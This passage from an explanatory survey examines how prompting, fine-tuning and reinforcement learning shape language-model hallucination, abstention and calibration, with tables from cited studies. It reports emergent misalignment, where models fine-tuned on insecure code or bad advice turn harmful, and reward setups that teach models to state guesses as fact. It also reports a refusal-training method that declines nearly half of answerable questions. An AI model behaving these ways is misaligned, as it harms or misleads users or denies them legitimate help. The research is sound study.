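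I-CALM's results are poor, however, when scored by the payoffs it announces. Abstaining every time would earn 0.40 per question. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 with I-CALM and 0.45 with simple permission, and the other two models also earned less than 0.40 with I-CALM. The models respond to the mention of rewards without calculating which choice would earn the most. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions and got 42.5% of those wrong, about the same error rate as before. But raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%.

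The size of the penalty stated in a prompt for wrong answers does not determine how certain the model must be before it answers, so anyone who relies on such a penalty should test its effect on the model they are using.

### Asking for a confidence figure

Instead of letting a model decide when to abstain, a user can ask how sure it is. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such figures were usable, though they depended on how the prompt asked for them. Their own results vary widely between models. The table covers all questions, including the forced guesses, and compares I-CALM with a baseline that simply ranks answers by stated confidence:

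| Model | Calibration error, baseline | Calibration error, I-CALM | Brier score, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Assigning 50% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence scored better than that, but Gemini's and Llama's scored worse, so assuming 50% would be more accurate than taking their figures literally. Llama's token probabilities were hardly better calibrated than its stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.44.

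Stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still rank answers usefully. Keeping only the 45% of Llama's answers with the highest stated confidence lowered its error rate from 68% to 57%. For GPT-5 mini, keeping the top 56% gave an error rate of 32%, slightly better than the 36% it reached when I-CALM let the model choose which questions to answer. A developer can find a suitable cut-off by testing the model on questions with known answers, but someone who reads "90% sure" in a single reply has no way to check that figure.

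### Why hints about quality matter less after post-training

A base model spreads its weight over many kinds of writer, so signs of care in the prompt can shift that weight a long way. Post-training has already moved most of the weight to one kind, the assistant, leaving less for a prompt to shift. In the earlier table, ten right answers put 97% of the weight on careful writers and bring accuracy to 94%, so a further hint that the writer is careful could add at most one percentage point.

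The experiments mostly fit this account. Three good examples greatly improved base models' answers, while 162 roles brought no gain in tuned models. Wei and colleagues found that reversed labels lowered the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model, to as little as 31%, but never lowered that of its instruction-tuned version clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones. How far a tuned model follows the evidence in a prompt thus depends on the kind of tuning. The model text-davinci-002, which readily followed reversed labels, was also instruction-tuned. None of these experiments gave a base model and its tuned version the same hint about quality, which would be the most direct test.

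Tuned models have learned to follow explicit instructions, so telling Llama to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it decline almost every question, but telling a model that it is an expert barely changes its accuracy. With a tuned model, stating what the answer should contain and when to decline is usually more useful than suggesting who is writing it.

Neither approach adds facts to the model. When Zong and colleagues counted forced guesses, GPT-5 mini answered about 46% of the questions correctly with the bare prompt, 48% with permission to abstain and 45% with I-CALM. The prompts changed which answers it gave but had little effect on how many questions it could answer correctly. Rewording a question can help a model retrieve a birthday that it has stored but failed to recall. If the birthday is not stored, the prompt has to include it, for instance in a page from a web search.

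## What supervised fine-tuning changes

A prompt has to supply its sample answers again for every question. Supervised fine-tuning builds their effect into the weights. Developers collect instructions, pair each one with a good response, and continue training the base model on these pairs with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. They usually count the loss on the response tokens only:

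loss = average over response tokens of −log p(token, given the instruction and the response so far)

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an instruction as input but doesn't train it to write instructions. The fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining text, and the best-known small one has about 750,000 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it again pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. If the sample responses open politely and go through the details in a numbered list, the model's responses will too. If they read like the work of a patient expert, the source mixture shifts towards that kind of writer. If 1,000 questions all get an answer other than "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the model always answers such questions, even when it hasn't stored the answer.

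### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how small the fine-tuning set can be. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow (a site of how-to articles) and 150 from a forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from a collection of language tasks.

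Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size that the researchers had tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves and judged half of them excellent and six inadequate.

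Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

The ratings support the claim about format. As with URIAL's three sample answers, most of the facts in the replies must have come from pretraining. But the raters chose the reply they preferred, so the ratings don't measure how many statements were true. The choice of examples also affects how confident the model sounds. Zhou and colleagues kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers and dropped those written in the first person, with words such as "I" and "my". This filter also removes "I think" and "I'm not sure", so the Stack Exchange examples teach the model to state things without hedging.

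### The dispute over LIMA

Later work supports the hypothesis for style better than for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Similarly, in its own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, a few examples of the required structure were enough for the fine-tuning stage, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

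*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of what post-training adds and gave only that part to a base model. This made the model's replies safe, but the model still did worse than the fully trained one on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

The dispute is partly about what the hypothesis means. Critics take it to mean that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance after very little tuning, and they show that many tasks need a lot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures how long a program has to be to get a given performance out of a model, and finds that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach the same strong performance. Both sides can be right, since an ability may be in the weights after pretraining and still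 take a lot of tuning to bring out.

None of this settles what happens when the sample responses contain facts that the model never stored.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't have

Suppose an annotator looks up a little-known researcher's birthday and writes it down correctly. If the base model does not know the date, training on this answer rewards it for stating one anyway. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who suggested that such examples teach models to hallucinate.

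Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To sort the facts, they asked each question with ten different sets of four sample questions and answers. For each set they took the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question:

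| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The sorting is imperfect because the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer. In a check of 100 answers that didn't match, ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. But fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, so the "unknown" label is mostly accurate.

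They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 facts. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Stopping at this peak is called early stopping. The table compares it with 50 passes, after which the model had learned everything in the set:

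| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over facts the model didn't know, it gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly, even though every answer in the training set was true.

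For mixed sets, a simple formula describes the effect well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the fine-tuning set is unknown to the model, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For instance, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

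Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when training stopped early, but it prevented most of the decline when training ran long. Early stopping is the easier remedy, though it may work less well when a developer tunes a model on many tasks and performance on them peaks at different times. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took findings like these into account for Llama 3 by matching the instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

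These results also show a limit of the LIMA hypothesis. The training sets all had the same size and format, but models trained on "maybe known" facts reached 70% accuracy on other such facts, while those trained on highly known facts reached 60%. So the choice of examples affects how well a model retrieves stored facts, as well as how it words the answer.

### Guessing and forgetting

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns a "blind guess" for questions it can't answer. It can't connect an unfamiliar question to the right answer, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. The best blind guess is the distribution P that minimises

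Σ loss(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples, where sᵢ is the target for example i

When a model cannot tell which answer is right, it minimizes its loss in supervised fine-tuning by matching the frequency of each answer among the examples it cannot tell apart. For unfamiliar birthdays, the model does best by spreading its probability over the calendar, at a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, for each date. If the developers replace all those dates with "I don't know", the model does best by always giving that answer, and the loss falls to zero.

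Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They used two training sets in which the familiar examples were distributed in the same way. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one set, and were all B or C in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's answers moved towards the pattern of the unfamiliar examples it was trained on.

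One experiment compared three fine-tuning sets of open trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly declined instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and the model trained on it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. Examples of declining therefore help only if they are on questions that the model being trained can't answer.

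Blind guessing explains what a model writes when it lacks an answer, but it explains less well why Gekhman's model lost answers it had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute that loss to interference between similar facts. They first confirmed the loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%.

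They then taught the model invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came only from a habit of asserting unknown facts, both kinds should do equal damage. But a million codes lowered accuracy on real places by at most 4 points, while a million realistic names lowered it by 39. Names that mixed real parts with codes fell in between in a test with 10,000 places:

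| Invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The proposed mechanism is that the model stores facts as links between the internal representation of a name and an answer. Learning a new fact then changes the scores for an old one:

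change in an old fact's score = push from the new answer × overlap between the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. The table fits this account well but doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of making up answers. Codes are easy to recognise, so the model could learn to make up answers after codes but not after real names.

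The two explanations lead to different remedies. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention heads, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%. To teach new facts as well, they used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and in further training added a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

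Ordinary instruction tuning did less damage. Tuning on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca set lowered accuracy on known facts from the base model's 82.0% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention heads were tuned. Another language model rated the self-distilled model's replies about as highly as those of the ordinarily tuned model.

Other papers propose measures that take less work or are more targeted. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a small number of known facts late in training, and *PRISM* (2026) changes the loss on tokens that carry facts to control how much confidence the model gains in those tokens. Such methods can protect facts the model already knows, but they don't by themselves teach it to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

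### Training a model to decline

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table gives shares of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracy and response rates for a half-unknown set:

| Training targets for unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stop | 43% | 57% | 0% |
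| Correct answers | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The change removed more than half of the wrong answers but also about a sixth of the right ones. Long training no longer did much harm.

An earlier method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, turned this kind of sorting into a general procedure:

1. The base model answers every question in the training set once.
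2. A program compares the answers with the reference answers and labels each question "certain" if the model was right and "uncertain" if it was wrong.
3. After each correct reference answer, the program adds a question asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
4. The developers fine-tune the model for one pass, counting the loss on the answer and the statement of certainty.
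5. In use, the model first answers and then states whether it is sure, so that an application can hold back doubtful answers.

The main test ranked answers by a mixture of the model's probability for the answer and for being sure. The score, average precision, is high if right answers come before wrong ones:

| Test questions | LLaMA 7B, ordinary tuning | LLaMA 7B, R-Tuning | LLaMA 13B, ordinary tuning | LLaMA 13B, R-Tuning |
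|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts), same subjects | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 58.2 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 66.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. But ordinary tuning left the larger model scoring below the smaller one on two of the four tests, so part of its gain comes from being compared with an unusually poor result. The smaller model gained little and got worse on one test.

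Labelling a question from a single answer is also unreliable, because the model may have guessed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, the procedure trains it to say "I am sure". A variant avoids this by sampling ten answers to each question and labelling as "uncertain" the half of the questions whose answers disagree most. This variant generally scored higher, though half will be the wrong proportion for many models.

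### Keeping sample answers within what the model has stored

A single label is not enough for a long answer, because a biography can contain both facts that the model has stored and facts that it hasn't. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with a pilot experiment on Llama 2 7B. Giving the model retrieved documents raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 39% to 55%. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on these more accurate biographies, only 36% of its claims were true, slightly fewer than the 38% after tuning on biographies it had written without the documents.

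FLAME therefore takes factual sample answers from the base model itself. A model first sorts the instructions into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story. For the stories, FLAME keeps the human responses. For the factual instructions, the base model sees five similar instructions with human responses and writes ten responses of its own. The developers then fine-tune on the combined set. Results for Llama 2 70B on 183 biographies were:

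| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five sample biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Tuned on human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Tuned with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

Tuning on human responses made the biographies longer and doubled the number of false claims. FLAME removed about a quarter of these false claims, but also about one true claim per biography. Its replies to general instructions were about as popular. On another set of factual instructions, the share of true claims did not improve.

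FLAME's success did not carry over to a smaller model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several methods on Qwen 3 4B, using about 3,500 examples from the same source as FLAME's. They point out that a base model's own answers can contain false claims, and tuning may then reinforce them. Their method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human response and checks each claim separately:

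1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the response into claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

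About 79% of the factual claims passed. The researchers then asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Tuning | Declined | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| Removing low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
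| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |
| Qwen's own full post-training | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% | about 4,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims and half of the supported ones, mostly by declining to write about half of the people. Qwen's own version declined almost as often but wrote far more supported claims about the rest. That version had much more training of several kinds, so the comparison doesn't show which kind helped. More examples alone don't seem to explain the difference, since tuning on Tülu 3, a much larger set, left the share of supported claims at 34%.

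Becker and colleagues also tested how the facts in the sample answers affect refusals when the number of refusals in training stays fixed. They built three training sets with the same questions, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When the answers contained only known factual claims, the tuned model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when the answers had equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 4 when they had only unknown claims. The blind-guess account predicts this result, because a model can't learn that unfamiliarity calls for a refusal if some unfamiliar examples get an answer and others a refusal.

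Training a model to decline also makes it decline questions it could answer. Becker and colleagues tested this on three sets, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The unanswerable questions rested on false premises or contained invented words. The refusal rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, human responses | Unanswerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, human responses | Answerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite |
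|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Ordinary questions with invented words | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

On the last set, Recall Rewrite declined nearly half of the answerable questions. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, most of them creative-writing tasks that didn't require factual accuracy. Scores that count a refusal as fully correct don't reflect this problem. By one such score, Recall Rewrite raised factuality on biographies from 34 to 76.

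### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

All these remedies assume that the sample responses are true. Researchers can test whether fine-tuning changes the kind of writer a model imitates by training the model on false or harmful responses. If fine-tuning taught only particular answers, bad examples in one field should do little harm to the model's answers in other fields.

The harm can spread to other topics. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on false answers, it also became less truthful about unrelated misconceptions. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more drastic change after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that these models gave harmful answers to open questions unrelated to code, such as ones about power and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary failure of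 safety training because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later studies produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many fields could cause emergent misalignment, in models with and without safety training. The researchers looked for features in the models' internal activity that changed with the fine-tuning. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", was especially influential. Strengthening it made a model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data reversed the change, even when the data was unrelated to the harmful behaviour. The small amount needed suggests that the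 bad examples had made the model more likely to imitate another kind of writer but had not erased the assistant's normal behaviour.

If so, that writer should already be in the base model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning, using random directions as a control. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the source in the training text. In four freely available models, they identified features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened, including some for sarcasm and deception. Strengthening just one of these features in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains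 and domination.

These studies mostly measure harmful intent rather than factual error, so they are indirect evidence about hallucination. A model that plays a villain may give bad medical advice for a different reason than one that lacks the facts. The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the harmful tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. They also found that the tuning shifted this activity in similar ways for training and test questions. How far bad answers spread may therefore depend partly on how similarly a model represents two questions, much as interference between facts depends on how similarly it represents two names.

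*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another rival explanation, in which the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct, rather than just switching to a worse one. To test which explanation is right, it proposes combining harmful fine-tuning with a second training goal that keeps the model's portrayals of other characters unchanged. If the assistant still becomes harmful, a shift in the weights of the source mixture would be enough to explain it.

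## Reinforcement learning from preferences and from correctness

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This ought to help with facts the model never stored, because the scorer can mark an invented birthday as wrong. But the result depends on what the scorer rewards, and both of the following methods can teach a model to state guesses as fact. In RLHF, the scorer is a reward model fitted to people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning from correctness, the scorer is a program or another model that compares the answer with a reference.

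### How a reward changes the probabilities

Developers usually want a high reward without moving the model too far from where it started. They therefore train it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer and r the reward. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training. The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model is

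π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, replace r in the objective with β ln[Z(x) · π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is the same formula solved for r. The objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where π equals π*.

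Suppose a model gives a careful answer 30% of the time and a confident wrong one 70% of the time. The table shows what happens when one of them gets a reward 1 higher than the other:

| β | Careful answer, if it gets the higher reward | Wrong answer, if it gets the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 99% |

With β = 0.5, the advantage multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e², or about 7.4, whether or not that answer is correct. The careful answer rises from 30% to 76%. If the wrong answer were favoured instead, it would rise from 70% to about 95%. The formula also only reweights answers that the reference model already gives, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

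Under this formula, calibration could get worse if the reward is higher for answers to which the reference model already assigns high probability. For example, if r = c · ln π_ref(y|x), then π* is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + c/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. This would explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct the calibration of their RLHF models by raising the temperature to 2.5, though real rewards don't follow the log-probability exactly.

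### What people reward

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses, using the same formula that QuRating used to rate web pages, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that one text is preferred to the other. If 60% of people prefer a flat statement to a hedged one, the flat statement's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the model initially uses each wording half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal model makes the flat statement 98% of the time. Training can thus greatly amplify a mild preference among raters, although it normally stops well before the optimum.

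Training on people's preferences has also made models more truthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, its answers were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can spot this kind of invention by reading the prompt, but has to do a search to spot a wrong birthday. A rater in a hurry may prefer the response that gives a date.

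GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its calibration error on part of MMLU rose about tenfold, from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074. The higher figure is still small compared with some of the errors below.

Those figures concern token probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined preference-training data for the cause of verbal overconfidence, and found that the people who compare responses are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias in the reward models they tested, which tended to score a response higher when it stated high confidence, whether or not the response was good. One of their remedies adds confidence statements to the reward model's training examples, so that it learns to favour high confidence only when the answer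 is good.

Asking a model to state its confidence may still be useful. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the confidence that RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they computed. It also cites work in which models were overconfident when they stated a figure, so stated confidence can be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be poorly calibrated.

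Developers can keep the method but replace human preferences with automated estimates of factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses to each prompt and split them into separate claims. They scored the claims either by checking them against reference texts or by measuring how consistently the model gave the same answer. They then used DPO to train the model to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair. With 7-billion-parameter models, error rates were 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than those of the chat version of Llama 2. DPO has the same optimal solution π* as above, so the gain came from a reward that tracks facts rather than from a different kind of training.

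### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours abstention

Checking answers against a reference removes the influence of raters' tastes, but it rewards guessing if the scorer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice. An answer that is right with probability p scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so any answer to which the model gives some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

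The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that can search the web. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

Most benchmarks use this kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a new hallucination benchmark would change little, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on all the others than one that abstains when unsure.

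OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22% and 26%, also shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty. The scores below are points per 100 questions, calculated from these percentages:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Score, no penalty for errors | 24 | 22 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

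The order reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, though neither was told of a penalty.

The proof shows what maximises a score, which is not quite what developers train for. OpenAI evidently accepted slightly lower accuracy for GPT-5-thinking-mini in return for far fewer errors. So the incentive is real, but developers can resist it. The proof can't establish how many do, because that depends on companies' choices.

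### Confidence targets

To make abstention worthwhile, the grader has to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs k and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make the threshold equal to some target t, set

k = t / (1 − t)

because k/(1 + k) is then t. Che and colleagues, whose work on such penalties comes up below, trace this threshold to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. The table gives the average score for a model that is 60% or 80% sure:

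| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score when 60% sure | Score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t ≈ 0.67.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence target in each question's instructions, as some human exams do. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some penalty, so the choice of winner is arbitrary. When the target is stated, a model that answers if its confidence is above the target and abstains otherwise can be best at every target. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates,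 without asking the model for a percentage.

Current models don't do this reliably on request. In the I-CALM experiments, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's error rate. The obvious next step is to build the penalty into the training reward rather than only state it in the prompt.

### What correctness rewards did to abstention

Rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones can make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems that can't be solved, for instance because a number is missing. On one test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of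 these problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets.

To repair this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems into unsolvable ones. One original problem gives the rate at which Julie should speak and how long her speech must last, and asks how many words she needs. Without the length of the speech, there is no answer. They replaced 10% of the training problems with such rewrites and rewarded "I don't know" on those:

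| Model | Unanswerable mathematics refused, ordinary training | Same, with 10% rewrites | Unanswerable factual questions refused, ordinary training | Same, with 10% rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by zero to five points. It fell by up to ten points on one competition test, but that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model needed 30% of rewrites before it learned to refuse.

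Because the training contained no factual questions, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the test can't quite establish this. All of its factual questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and all of its answerable questions were mathematics. A model that had learned to decline anything other than a mathematics problem would also have scored 99%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged about 87% of them to be properly unanswerable, so the training also sometimes rewarded "I don't know" on a problem with a solution.

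OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Rewarding correct answers without penalizing wrong ones should have this effect, although o3 differed from o1 in other ways that OpenAI didn't publish.

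*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a broader range of reasons to abstain, using 20 sets of questions with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary information. In one, a user states the dose of a drug per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made them worse at abstaining.

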